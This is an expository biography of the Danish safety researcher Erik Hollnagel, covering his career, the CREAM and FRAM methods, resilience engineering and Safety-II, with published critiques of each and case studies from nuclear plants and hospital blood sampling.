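# Erik Hollnagel: his career, collaborators and main books

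## From psychology to nuclear control rooms and human reliability, 1962 to 1999

Erik Hollnagel is a Danish psychologist who studies how people keep complicated technical systems running and why they sometimes fail to. He spent the first half of his career on nuclear control rooms and methods for estimating human error. He later helped found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working under expected and unexpected conditions. He has since written on automation and artificial intelligence.

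| Dates | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1968 | I/S Datacentralen af 1959, Copenhagen | Computer programmer |
| 1971–1978 | University of Aarhus | Associate professor of psychology |
| 1978–1982 | Risø National Laboratory, Roskilde | Research fellow |
| 1982–1985 | OECD Halden Reactor Project, Norway | Head of man-machine interaction research |
| 1985–1986 | University of Copenhagen | Associate professor |
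| 1985–1993 | Computer Resources International, Copenhagen | Senior researcher, department manager, principal scientist |
| 1993–1995 | Human Reliability Associates, Lancashire | Technical director |
| 1995–1999 | OECD Halden Reactor Project | Principal advisor |
| 1997–1999 | Linköping University, mechanical engineering | Visiting professor |
| 1999–2006/2008 | Linköping University, computer science | Professor of human-machine interaction |
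| Before 2018 | Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Trondheim | Visiting professor |
| 2006–2011 | MINES ParisTech | Professor and industrial safety chair |
| 2011–2017 | Centre for Quality Improvement, Region of Southern Denmark | Chief consultant |
| In post 2018 | University of Southern Denmark | Professor (emeritus by 2023) |
| In post 2018 and 2019 | Jönköping, Sweden | Senior professor |
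| In post 2018 to 2023 | Macquarie University, Sydney | Visiting professorial fellow |

Most of these dates come from a biography from the PreAccident Investigation Podcast (2018). For the later years, PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019) confirms the posts at Jönköping and Macquarie, and Hollnagel (2023) describes himself in slides for a talk as emeritus at Linköping, Paris and Southern Denmark.

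Hollnagel worked as a programmer for six years before turning to psychology. He was teaching the subject at Aarhus by 1971 and stayed there until 1978. He has an M.Sc. in psychology from Copenhagen and a Ph.D. in psychology from Aarhus, but the biography does not date either degree or give the topic of his doctoral thesis.

### Risø after Three Mile Island

A man-machine system is a technical process and the people who control it, studied together. An example is a reactor with its instruments, automatic controls and shift crew. Plant designers had a practical reason to care about the people, because reviews of major failures and accidents repeatedly found a large human contribution in 70 per cent of cases, as Rasmussen noted in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*.

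In 1978 Hollnagel joined the Electronics Department at Risø, Denmark's nuclear research laboratory, where Jens Rasmussen, an engineer by training, was the leading figure. The group already studied real operators at work. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* describes how its members tried out a prototype digital console in a research reactor, observed professionals tracing electronic faults and running a conventional power station, and analysed more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries.

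In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Hollnagel recalls in *1981-1990* that the aftermath influenced the laboratory's agenda at the start of the 1980s. Hollnagel's *1981* lists thirteen of his reports from that year, on experiments with control engineers, ways of observing operators' decisions and how to validate new control room designs.

Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981) wrote one of the thirteen, *Notes on human performance analysis*, to make data about nuclear operators comparable whatever their source. They considered four sources, each with gaps: the routine event reports that plants file, interviews after an incident, training simulators and research simulators. An event report typically covers one bad decision in a checklist and a few lines of free text, and plants file such reports only when something has gone wrong. A simulator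 also shows normal operation, and because the experimenter knows which fault is coming, they can have the recording equipment ready.

Their analysis has five levels. The first is raw data, which are fragments such as a log entry or a remark on tape. The analyst arranges these along a time line in the operators' own vocabulary, then translates them into the formal terms of a theory of decision making. Comparing many translated events yields a prototypical performance, the way operators generally handle that kind of disturbance. The fifth level describes competence without context, meaning the strategies, mental models and criteria that an operator could bring to any situation of that class. To predict behaviour in an unbuilt control room, a designer starts from competence and adds context.

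For a single failure, Hollnagel and colleagues separated what failed, how it failed and why. To find out what failed, the analyst asks, in a fixed order, whether the operator noticed that something needed doing, identified the state of the plant, chose an acceptable goal, chose a suitable task and procedure, and carried out the acts correctly. The analyst classifies the event by the first step for which the answer is no.

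Rasmussen's influence is clearest in the treatment of how things fail. He distinguished between acting from highly trained routine, applying stored rules and know-how, and reasoning from an understanding of how the plant works. In routine action, a habit can take over where it does not belong. When applying rules, an operator may respond to a familiar cue instead of the full pattern, and when reasoning, may overlook a side effect. The "why" of a failure is its outside cause, such as an equipment fault that interrupts the task. Noise and heat count separately as "performance shaping factors" because they do not start a failure themselves but change the odds that something else will.

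The report also contains a caution that Hollnagel later took much further. An analyst can judge an act a malfunction only by comparing it with some normal or expected act. Whether an act is an "error" therefore depends on a standard that the event alone does not supply.

### Halden and HAMMLAB

In 1982 Hollnagel moved to the OECD Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, to head its division for man-machine interaction. Hollnagel writes that he helped establish the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory (HAMMLAB) with Ed Marshal, Sue Baker and many others. Researchers there could stage incidents in a simulated plant and watch a crew deal with them.

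The laboratory was still in use long after his first stay. In the International Empirical HRA Study, whose conclusions the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published, 14 licensed crews worked through scenarios in HAMMLAB, while 13 teams of analysts, using only descriptions of the scenarios, tried to predict how the crews would do. Very few methods for predicting human failure had been tested this way before.

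### The 1983 paper with David Woods

By this time Hollnagel had concluded that the available theories were inadequate. In *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, Hollnagel and Lind (1982) wrote that technology had produced systems too complex for traditional approaches. They saw no viable solution in either control theory, the mathematics engineers use to regulate systems, or human factors, the discipline of fitting equipment to its users.

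Hollnagel worked out an alternative with David Woods, an American who had earned a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Purdue University in 1979 and gone straight to the Westinghouse research centre, where he worked on control room interfaces for power plants. In a 1983 paper in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, they named the approach cognitive systems engineering. It involves studying what people and machines do together instead of studying each separately. The journal's successor reprinted the paper in 1999.

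In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods argued against analysis that treats the operator and the machine as separate parts. The usual analysis described the machine in engineering terms and the human in physical and physiological ones, and assumed that mechanistic principles could break down the whole. Adding a better model of the operator to a good model of the plant should then give a good model of both. Hollnagel and Woods objected that each half already contains a version of the other. Operators act on a model they hold of the machine, and the machine contains an image of the operator, in the sense that its designer built assumptions about the user into the displays and controls.

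Suppose a lamp on the panel lights when the command to close a valve is sent. The operator takes the lamp to mean that the valve has closed, and one day the valve sticks. The lamp works and the operator's eyesight is excellent, but what the designer assumed doesn't match what the operator believes. A more detailed model of the lamp or of human vision would not reveal this danger.

Hollnagel and Woods therefore changed the unit of analysis. They defined a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. The definition does not mention people or brains, so a crew and its control room can together count as one cognitive system. The designer's job then becomes matching the machine's built-in image of its users to how they actually think, from the first task analysis to the final evaluation.

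Two books, both called *Joint Cognitive Systems*, developed the idea two decades later. The first, subtitled *Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), centred on control and treated people and technology as one system because together they keep a process on course. The second, *Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), with Woods as first author, examined recurring patterns in how such systems adapt and break down in real work.

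### Industry, and the problem of human reliability

Hollnagel returned to Denmark in 1985 and at first divided his time between the University of Copenhagen and Computer Resources International, a Copenhagen company. After a few years he moved to the company full-time, with, as he puts it, "no regrets over the loss of an academic career". In 1993 he became technical director of Human Reliability Associates, a British consultancy, and in 1995 he went back to Halden as principal advisor.

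The consultancy's name reflects the subject he worked on, human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Nuclear risk assessors use these estimates to calculate the chance of an accident from a chain of events (the pump stops, the backup does not start, the operator does not open the valve in time), each of which needs a probability. Early methods treated the operator much like the equipment. The analyst took a standard error rate for the type of task and adjusted it for factors such as stress or poor training. A simplified method called SPAR-H is similar, using baseline error probabilities and eight performance shaping factors, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025).

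That review places Hollnagel's method, CREAM, in a second generation of methods that emerged in the 1990s and tried to account for thinking and context. His 1998 book, *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, joined psychologists' work on explaining past accidents with reliability analysts' work on predicting failures, which had developed with too little contact between them. In *CREAM*, an introduction from about 2002, Hollnagel argued that a new method was needed because industrial jobs now involve more "thinking" and less "doing", so a method built around manual tasks and written procedures misses much of what can go wrong.

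### How CREAM gets from conditions to a probability

CREAM has a basic version for screening and an extended one for detail. The basic version starts from a description of the task, but the calculation uses only the conditions under which people do it. The analyst rates nine of them:

- adequacy of the organisation
- working conditions
- the man-machine interface and operational support
- availability of procedures and plans
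- number of simultaneous goals
- available time
- time of day
- training and expertise
- quality of crew collaboration

Each rating counts as improving reliability, reducing it or making no significant difference. Two of the nine conditions, the number of goals and the time of day, can never count as improving it. After adjusting for conditions that affect one another, the analyst counts the improving and reducing ratings and looks up the pair of totals on a chart, which gives one of four control modes. These modes describe how much control the crew has over events. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, set out the modes and their ranges as follows.

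| Control mode | How the crew chooses its next action | Probability that an action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Haphazardly, with no chance to think | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Opportunistic | From habit or surface features, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Tactical | By planned procedure, with some ad hoc departures | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Strategic | With time to consider wider aims | 0.000005 to 0.01 |

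A crew on night shift might face a fault for which its procedures are inappropriate and its training inadequate. If the other six conditions are neutral, three conditions reduce reliability and none improve it. This combination falls in the opportunistic region of the chart, where any given action has between a 1 and a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the same fault occurs on the day shift, with appropriate procedures and adequate training, one condition improves reliability and none reduce it. The mode is then tactical, and the range drops to between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

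The estimate fell because the conditions changed, and the calculation used no information about the individual operators' minds. This is the 1983 argument in numerical form. However, the ranges are very wide and overlap, so a failure probability of 5 per cent is compatible with either shift.

The extended version narrows the estimate by looking at each step of the task. The analyst decides whether the step mainly calls for observation, interpretation, planning or execution, then picks the most likely of 13 types of failure. The analyst multiplies that failure's standard probability by weights for the nine conditions.

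The French researchers Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023) used this version of CREAM to study how inspectors failed to record a crack in a nuclear plant weld. Before a leak in 2016 revealed the crack, the weld had been radiographed three times. Five qualified people had made six readings of the films and recorded no crack, yet a later rereading found an image 70 mm long. For *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, the researchers observed film readers at two plants for two weeks, held twenty interviews and five focus groups, and divided the reading of a radiograph into 31 sub-tasks. They judged CREAM well suited to estimating how working conditions affect inspection, and cited independent studies in support of the control modes.

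### An outside test, and Hollnagel's own verdict

Bedford and Bayley, in a working paper from the University of Strathclyde, tested whether the basic and extended versions give consistent results by running all 31,104 possible sets of ratings through both. Control was tactical in 52 per cent of cases, opportunistic in 37, scrambled in about 7 and strategic in 4. On average, almost 70 per cent of the extended version's probabilities fell within the range that the basic version gives for the same conditions, but all 13 types of failure fell within it together in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

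It is easy to find a case where their figures conflict. The highest standard probability for a failure of interpretation is 0.2. Under the best possible conditions, the weights multiply it by 0.1, which gives 0.02. The basic version assigns the same conditions to the strategic mode, where no failure probability should exceed 0.01.

Redrawing the chart would not fix this. The standard probabilities for observation failures span a factor of 70, and the weights scale them all equally, so that spread remains. The scrambled range spans only a factor of 10 and the opportunistic range a factor of 50, so neither can contain them all. Bedford and Bayley concluded that analysts should treat the two versions as distinct models, rather than see the basic one as just a simplification of the other.

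In fairness to Hollnagel, they add that he offered his numbers as plausible, not definitive. Users have not always copied them consistently. Larouzee and colleagues give 0.02 as the standard probability of a faulty diagnosis and 0.00005 as the bottom of the strategic range, and both differ by a factor of ten from the values in Bedford and Bayley. Anyone who relies on a CREAM estimate should therefore check which table it came from.

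Kim, Seong and Hollnagel (2006) revised one part of the method in *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM*. They replaced the fixed reading of the chart with a Bayesian network, which calculates how probable each mode is. Others have applied CREAM in new industries, as in *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation based on fuzzy CREAM* and *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN*, a case study of a petrochemical control room.

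By 2012 Hollnagel had given up the method, and he called it obsolete in a disclaimer added to his own introduction to it. The method concentrates on how actions fail, but he now thought the proper subject was the variability of performance. He had come to call the older outlook Safety-I, which defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. The method also examines only the human component of the system, which is surprising because it descends from the 1983 paper. Finally, it indirectly supports the notion of "error", which he now considered theoretically vacuous.

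Wider intervals would have answered Bedford and Bayley's complaint about consistency, but not Hollnagel's objections, because he no longer believed it made sense to measure the reliability of "cognitive processes". "CREAM was a good idea at the time, but isn't any longer", he wrote. He would have kept only the A and the M of the name, for analysis and method, and perhaps put a V for variability in front. He thought it was a short step from there to FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which models work as linked functions whose variations can combine. He described FRAM as in a way the method CREAM might have been had he known more in the 1990s.

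## Linköping and Paris: the founding of resilience engineering, 1999 to 2011

When Hollnagel arrived at Linköping in 1999, he had already developed a method for estimating how often people fail. By 2011, when he left the industrial safety chair at MINES ParisTech, he was arguing that failures have no special mechanism, and that anyone who studies only failures will miss what keeps a plant or a hospital running. He reached this view through a question about accident investigation.

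### Three ways to explain an accident

An accident model is an investigator's general idea, often unstated, of how accidents happen. In *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004), Hollnagel argued that this idea largely determines how the investigator works and what the analysis can achieve. He compared sequential, epidemiological and systemic models.

Suppose a laboratory receives a tube of one patient's blood labelled with another patient's name. A sequential model, of which Heinrich's domino model of 1931 is the classic example, treats the accident as the end of a chain of events in which each causes the next. The investigator traces the chain back to a nurse who skipped an identity check. An epidemiological model adds weaknesses that already existed. In the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990, the slices are defences, the holes are their weaknesses,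 and an accident happens when the holes line up. An investigator using this model would also find the short staffing that had weakened a second check.

In a systemic model, an accident can happen without anything breaking. The label printer was slow, the nurse knew the patient by sight, and two patients' labels lay on the same desk. All three were ordinary on that ward and harmless on most days. Hollnagel called such a coincidence a concurrence, meaning that things happen at the same time and so affect each other. In his opening chapter of Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson's *Resilience Engineering* (2006), he wrote that an analyst may sometimes have to conclude that an accident happened although "nothing really went wrong".

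The same chapter weakens the case for the calculations he had designed CREAM to perform. Risk assessors use event trees, which branch into success or failure at each step after an initial fault, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of conditions that would produce it. Hollnagel accepted both for incidents and smaller accidents. He argued that most major accidents come from several factors with no obvious prior relation to one another, and that no fixed tree can represent such combinations. A probability of human failure applies to one branch of such a tree, so if he was right, a more accurate probability would not help much. However, he gave no count of major accidents to support the word "most".

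### Söderköping and the 2006 book

Fourteen senior researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, from 25 to 29 October 2004 for the first symposium on resilience engineering. They discussed, among other things, how an organisation might notice a slow drift towards failure before anything broke down. The resulting book, which Hollnagel edited with David Woods and Nancy Leveson, came out in January 2006. Evans (2006), in *Resilience Engineering*, a review for a Royal Aeronautical Society group, reports that Sweden's civil aviation and nuclear authorities sponsored the book, which contains 21 papers from the meeting.

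Hollnagel was one of the founders of resilience engineering, but Woods was already using the term a year before the Söderköping symposium. In September 2003, Ohio State University's *"Hindsight Bias" Could Hide Real Lessons Of Columbia Accident Report, Expert Says* reported that Woods described it as a newly emerging area of research. The university's biography, *Woods, David*, dates his work on it to 2000–2003 and presents it as part of the response to several NASA accidents.

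Woods contributed the NASA cases. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, after debris had damaged a wing during launch. Woods advised the investigation board on decision-making, organisational factors and hindsight bias, and his prepared statement for a Senate hearing that October appears in *The Future of NASA* (U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2003). He warned that people who ask why NASA kept flying with a "known problem" have already forgotten how uncertain the problem looked beforehand. More generally, he argued that organisations most need to search for risks when they are under heavy pressure to produce, which is when they can least spare anyone to do it.

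*How to Design a Safety Organization*, his own chapter in the book, compares the Columbia accident with an earlier run of failed Mars missions. In both cases, managers were under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" and got poor feedback about shrinking safety margins, so they accepted riskier and riskier decisions without meaning to.

Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came from system safety and software engineering. She too thought that describing an accident as a chain of events works well when a component breaks but explains little about accidents in complex systems. In her accident model, STAMP, accidents happen when a system does not adequately enforce the constraints that keep it safe. Hollnagel supplied the account of ordinary work, which he and Woods had been developing since their 1983 paper.

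In Evans's view, the book offers a philosophy worth considering but "does not really articulate a solution". That criticism was fair at the time, because Hollnagel names a functional resonance accident model in his chapter as the tool for identifying risks but does not show how to use it.

The meetings continued while he was in Paris, with symposia at Juan-les-Pins in 2006 and 2008 and at Sophia Antipolis in 2011. In their summary of the 2006 meeting in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006) contrast the new field with conventional approaches dominated by hindsight, error tabulation and probabilistic risk management. Hollnagel had spent much of the 1990s on the last two. Hollnagel, Rigaud and Besnard (2011) record in *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium* that a new Resilience Engineering Association held its first general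 assembly that year.

### Why success and failure have the same source

Performance variability is Hollnagel's term for the everyday adjustments by which people fit their work to conditions. He argued that the people who write procedures cannot foresee every situation, so workers have to fill the gaps, and they do so approximately because they have limited time and information. Usually this goes well. People learn which variations recur, prepare for them and save the time they would otherwise spend assessing each situation afresh. Occasionally the same habit leads to an accident. Hollnagel used the phrase "failure is the flip side of success" to express the idea that the act before an accident is the same kind of act that came before hundreds of successes.

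Hollnagel had warned in 1981 that an act counts as an error only by comparison with some standard. He now went further and wrote that normal actions can, "by definition, not be wrong".

That definition is useful against blame. If two nurses skip the same check and only one mislabels a tube, the incident report will describe that nurse's conduct as the cause and never mention the other's. But skipping the check is still less safe than making it, because it raises the odds of a mix-up on every shift, and a manager can know this before one happens. Hollnagel partly allowed for this by requiring that adjustments stay under control, and he borrowed the engineering term "damping" for the gradual suppression of deviations. Someone still has to judge in advance which adjustments need damping.

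In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Hollnagel named the most common adjustment the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO), the choice between spending time on preparation and getting the work done. A hospital worker gave an example in a study of blood sampling that Hollnagel co-wrote. The worker liked to double-check the patient's identity, but said that on a totally busy day the check "can sometimes go out the window". Another said that after seeing so many patients, you think you know this one and forget to check.

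Hospital staff who skip an identity check are nearly always right about who the patient is, and the minute they save goes to the next person in the queue, which the hospital also wants. Telling them to be more careful uses up that minute without freeing time elsewhere. More staff, or a quicker way of checking, would ease the trade-off. Hollnagel gave a whole chapter of the book to the usefulness of performance variability. The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off principle describes such choices better than it predicts their results, since it has no unit for thoroughness and can't be used to calculate how many checks a ward can safely drop.

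### What resilience means, and the four abilities

Hollnagel's definition of resilience changed between two of the field's books. In 2006 he defined it as an organisation's intrinsic ability to keep or regain a dynamically stable state, so that it can go on operating after a major mishap or under continuous stress. A dynamically stable organisation is always adjusting, but its adjustments do not run out of control. In *Resilience Engineering in Practice* (2010), he defined resilience as a system's intrinsic ability to adjust how it functions before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it can sustain required operations under expected and unexpected conditions.

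A hospital that keeps operating through a power cut is resilient by either definition, but the later one also covers a hospital that adds staff before an ordinary winter rush, when there may be no mishap to recover from. In *Resilience Engineering*, an undated page on his website, Hollnagel explains that the old wording contrasted a working system with a broken one and covered only threat, risk or stress. He has since added opportunities to the definition, because he thinks a system that cannot use them is not much better off in the long term than one that cannot handle threats. His eventual aim is to separate resilience from safety altogether. Each of these steps makes the idea more widely useful but harder to distinguish from good management.

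The four abilities describe what an organisation must be able to do to perform this way:

- **Respond:** act when something happens, including something unexpected.
- **Monitor:** watch for the signs that a response is needed.
- **Learn:** use experience to change both what it watches for and what it does.
- **Anticipate:** prepare for developments that have not happened yet.

Hollnagel builds up the four abilities in order. A hospital that only monitors and responds will call in help when blood samples pile up. It may survive, but he does not consider it really resilient. If it also learns, it changes the rota or calls for help sooner after a bad week. If it anticipates, it adds staff before the next group of junior doctors rotates in, because inexperienced doctors tend to order more tests. The prediction may be wrong, however, and the effort wasted. In his scheme, the most advanced organisations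 also consider how the world will react to the changes they make.

Hollnagel described the four abilities as founded on pragmatic reasoning rather than empirical data, according to *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years by Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025). The list did not come from comparing organisations that coped with ones that did not. He later considered adding the potential to plan, communicate and adapt. The Resilience Analysis Grid, which turns the four abilities into questions for a particular organisation, is best read as a structured checklist.

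Writers also disagree about what "resilience" means. In 2015 Woods distinguished four things that people call resilience: rebounding to a stable state, withstanding greater stress (robustness), stretching to cope with a surprise, and remaining able to adapt over the long term. He argued that the field's real subject is the last two, and that confusing resilience with robustness is misleading. Yet Hollnagel's 2006 definition is closest to rebound, and Evans summarised the book's subject as "robustness to hazards".

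These meanings can conflict. An organisation that restores its old routines after every shock is good at rebounding but may be bad at adapting, so two studies that both report "more resilience" may have found opposite things. Herrera and colleagues, who work in the field and chose their sources selectively, ask whether so many views will make the concept meaningless. They also find that the field still relies mostly on analysing past events, although it advocates looking ahead, and that it needs more solid evidence that the measures it proposes to managers improve actual work. Researchers can avoid the confusion over meaning in any single study by choosing one definition and stating which operations the organisation has to sustain, but the shortage of evidence is harder to fix.

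### How FRAM works

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) began as the accident model in Hollnagel's 2004 book. He turned it into a general method for studying everyday work and published the handbook in 2012, just after he left Paris. Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) set out the method's four steps in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*.

The analyst first identifies the functions, which are what people or equipment do to get the work done, and describes each with up to six aspects. The right-hand column below shows how an analyst might fill in the aspects for labelling a blood sample.

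| Aspect | Meaning | Labelling a blood sample |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The filled tube |
| Output | The result | The labelled tube |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can begin | Someone has confirmed who the patient is |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A label and a free member of staff |
| Control | What regulates how people do it | The rules on what a label must show |
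| Time | What limits when or how fast they do it | The next patient is waiting |

The output of one function becomes an input, precondition, resource, control or time limit for another. Analysts draw each function as a hexagon with one of these six aspects at each corner, and join the corners of different hexagons with lines.

In the second step, the analyst describes how each output varies in everyday work. It may come on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. In the third step, the analyst traces these variations along the lines from one function to the next. A late output from one function can cause the next to be rushed, and a careful check later on can make up for an earlier mistake. The term "resonance" is an analogy with physics, where small, well-timed pushes build up into a large swing. In FRAM, it means that several ordinary variations coincide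 and produce a much larger outcome than any would alone. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for ways to monitor and control the variability.

A FRAM model contains all the possible connections. To study a particular situation, the analyst picks out the connections active in it. This selection is called an instantiation. Unlike CREAM, FRAM never requires a probability.

### Blood sampling in four Scottish hospitals

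Pickup, Atkinson, Hollnagel and colleagues applied FRAM to mislabelled blood tubes in *Blood sampling* (2017). In 2014 the National Health Service in Scotland processed 495,094 samples, with one "wrong blood in tube" incident for every 7,583 successful samples. The researchers spent three months at four hospitals, where they observed staff taking blood 50 times and interviewed 15 people. They also analysed 61 incident reports from across Scotland.

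The researchers' model has 31 functions. One of them, labelling the sample, depends on seven others, more than any other function they list, so variation in any of those seven can affect it. When the researchers compared an outpatient clinic with an emergency, they found that staff do the same work in a different order.

| Function | Place in the outpatient sequence | Place in the emergency sequence |
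|---|---|---|
| Complete the request | 3rd | 6th |
| Print and collect the labels | 4th | 7th |
| Check the request form | 5th | 8th |
| Locate the patient | 6th | 1st |
| Check the patient's identity | 8th | No fixed place |
| Take the blood | 12th | 5th |
| Label the sample | 13th | 9th |

In an emergency, the patient's identity may be unknown, so the request has to wait for a temporary number. The blood is already in the tube by the time the labels print, so staff can no longer use the form to check the patient's identity before taking it. The person who took the blood may stay with the patient while a colleague labels the tube, perhaps with another patient's labels close by. Each person's choice is sensible, but together these choices remove most of the chances to catch a mistake.

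The clinic has its labels ready in advance, but its patients wear no wristbands, several staff work with several patients in one room, and staff are less inclined to check patients they recognise. Staff may skip the identity check there too, but for different reasons. A rule that everyone must check more carefully would address neither set of reasons.

The study also found physical obstacles that have little to do with staff diligence. Staff must label pre-transfusion samples by hand, often in gloves, on a shiny curved tube with boxes about 2 mm high. In the incident reports, doctors accounted for 42 per cent of incidents and phlebotomists, who specialise in taking blood, for 3 per cent. But nobody had recorded how many samples each group took, so Pickup and colleagues could not say which group was more likely to make a mistake.

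Sujan and colleagues report that the team proposed seven improvements, including quicker repair of label printers and feedback to staff on their successes as well as their failures. Five members of the hospitals' governance and improvement team rated how far each proposal might strengthen the four abilities. Then staff changed, senior managers' priorities shifted, and nobody fully implemented or evaluated the improvements. Evaluation would have been difficult anyway. The national figures imply about 65 incidents a year in all of Scotland, so four hospitals would need many years of data to show a fall.

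### Whether anyone can check a FRAM result

The blood study is typical in this respect. Sujan and colleagues, who all had experience with the method, looked back at five health care applications, and three had no data on actual improvements. In a fourth, on fluoride varnish for children's teeth, they concede that just interviewing dentists about the obstacles might have produced similar recommendations. The fifth, in a neurosurgical unit, took 320 person-hours and did have a follow-up, but it used the Resilience Analysis Grid, another of Hollnagel's tools.

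A weaker test is whether analysts agree, and there is a little evidence that they do. Two researchers on the dental study independently sorted their material into functions and agreed 84 per cent of the time. This shows that they read the interviews in a similar way, but not that the model is right.

Sujan and colleagues do not think analysts always need to agree. Some analysts use FRAM to describe a system objectively, so their models of the same ward should look much alike. Others use it to interpret what workers tell them, and accept that analysts may reasonably differ. This second use can still help a team see how its members depend on one another. But if disagreement doesn't indicate a mistake, it is hard to say what would. Because both versions of CREAM produced numbers, Bedford and Bayley could show that they contradicted each other. FRAM usually produces a diagram and a discussion,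 which contain much less that can be tested.

A more practical weakness is that the fourth step is "significantly underspecified", as Sujan and colleagues put it, because the handbook offers little beyond advice to monitor and control variability. Users may take this advice as a reason to suppress the adjustments that, by Hollnagel's own account, success depends on. Leveson, his former co-editor, is more critical of the method's foundations. *Safety III* (2020) discusses FRAM under the heading of linear chain-of-events models, alongside the domino and Swiss cheese models.

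## Southern Denmark and Jönköping: health care, Safety-II and its critics

Hollnagel told PSNet in 2019 that he started in health care while he was professor of computer science at Linköping, when staff at the university hospital approached him about improving their training in risk and safety. Health care became his main subject in 2011, when he went to Denmark as chief consultant to the Region of Southern Denmark's quality centre, a post he held until 2017. He was also a professor at the University of Southern Denmark's institute for regional health research. *Health Care* (Hollnagel, 2017), the slides for a keynote talk, lists a senior professorship at Jönköping alongside the Danish chair, so the two posts overlapped. His subject at Jönköping was patient safety.

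Hollnagel thought hospitals resembled air traffic management more than aviation, the industry they liked to compare themselves with. People often describe a nuclear operator's work as 99 per cent boredom and 1 per cent panic, he said, and health care has much less boredom and much more panic. An airline can also cancel a flight in bad weather, while an emergency department usually has to treat the patient whatever the conditions.

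Hollnagel's two main partners in this work were Robert Wears, an emergency physician at the University of Florida in Jacksonville, and Jeffrey Braithwaite, a health services researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney. Wears was already working on resilience engineering in 2006, when he and S. J. Perry presented a case study at the Juan-les-Pins symposium about an emergency department that lost its ability to cope and then recovered it. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite edited *Resilient Health Care* (2013) and *The Resilience of Everyday Clinical Work* (2015), which apply resilience engineering to clinical work. They also built up the Resilient Health Care Net, a network whose members met to compare studies.

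### The premises of Safety-II

Hollnagel made the case for Safety-II in three texts. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), which he wrote with Jörg Leonhardt and others for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, states the premises. He expanded them into a book, *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). He then adapted the 2013 paper for hospitals with Wears and Braithwaite in a paper also titled *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015).

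In 2000 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, a report on medical harm, and President Clinton endorsed its goal of halving errors in five years. Hospitals borrowed industrial methods that treated front-line staff as one more component that could fail. Fifteen years later, Hollnagel and his co-authors called the improvement "glacially slow". They blamed the assumptions behind the borrowed methods, which industry had developed between about 1965 and 1985 for simpler workplaces.

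One of these assumptions is that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart. This works for a CT scanner, which engineers built from parts, but Hollnagel argued that it does not work for an intensive care unit, because the unit has no natural components. Yet his own method, FRAM, divides work into functions, 31 of them in the Scottish study of blood sampling. His objection makes more sense as a warning against judging each function on its own.

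He also rejected the idea that every part either works or fails. A pump may do one or the other, but a nurse's performance varies in quality and almost never stops altogether. In the older view, which he called the hypothesis of different causes, good results come from following the plan and bad results from malfunction or disobedience. Hollnagel attributed both to the same everyday adjustments. Managers who suppress variation to prevent failures will therefore also lose some successes. The 2015 paper gives the example of an emergency doctor who would have almost no time to treat anyone if required to read and apply a guideline of fifty or more pages for every patient with a headache.

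The remaining premise, emergence, builds on Hollnagel's earlier idea of concurrence. It adds that the ordinary conditions behind a bad outcome may no longer exist when the investigators arrive. For example, a nurse had a headache, a doctor's daughter was getting married, or two departments were quarrelling over resources. Hollnagel and colleagues concluded that cause-and-effect models cannot explain the world. But a headache is an ordinary cause. It is useless to an investigator because nobody can find it a month later or prevent the next one. These examples are a good reason to improve general working conditions, but they do not refute causal explanation.

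Both white papers accept that most adverse events are fairly simple and that existing methods can deal with them. The case for a new approach therefore depends on the "growing number" of events for which those methods fail, but neither paper gives a figure.

### What the arithmetic shows

If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, 9,999 events go right for each one that goes wrong. A safety department that studies only failures ignores 99.99 per cent of events. A EUROCONTROL paper illustrated this with airline figures for 2012, when 37.5 million flights had 75 accidents, or one for every 500,000 flights. Fifteen of those accidents killed 414 people. The paper credits the low accident rate to pilots, controllers and engineers who adjusted their work to the conditions.

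The same figures could support the opposite conclusion. Airlines had their safest year on record in 2012, when, by the paper's own account, regulators demanded detailed reports of what went wrong and required none about what went right. Airlines therefore set the record under the kind of management that the paper proposes to change. That gives little reason to study accidents less, though it does not prove that studying them made flying safe.

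The 2015 paper keeps the illustration of 1 failure in 10,000 but adds that the failure rate for hospital patients is a few per cent, and up to 10 per cent, depending on how one counts. At the highest rate, nine cases go right for each one that goes wrong. Hollnagel and his co-authors wrote that the principle is the same. But they also argued that accidents are hard to learn from because they are rare, and that argument is much weaker for a hospital that admits 20,000 patients a year and may have up to 2,000 failures to study.

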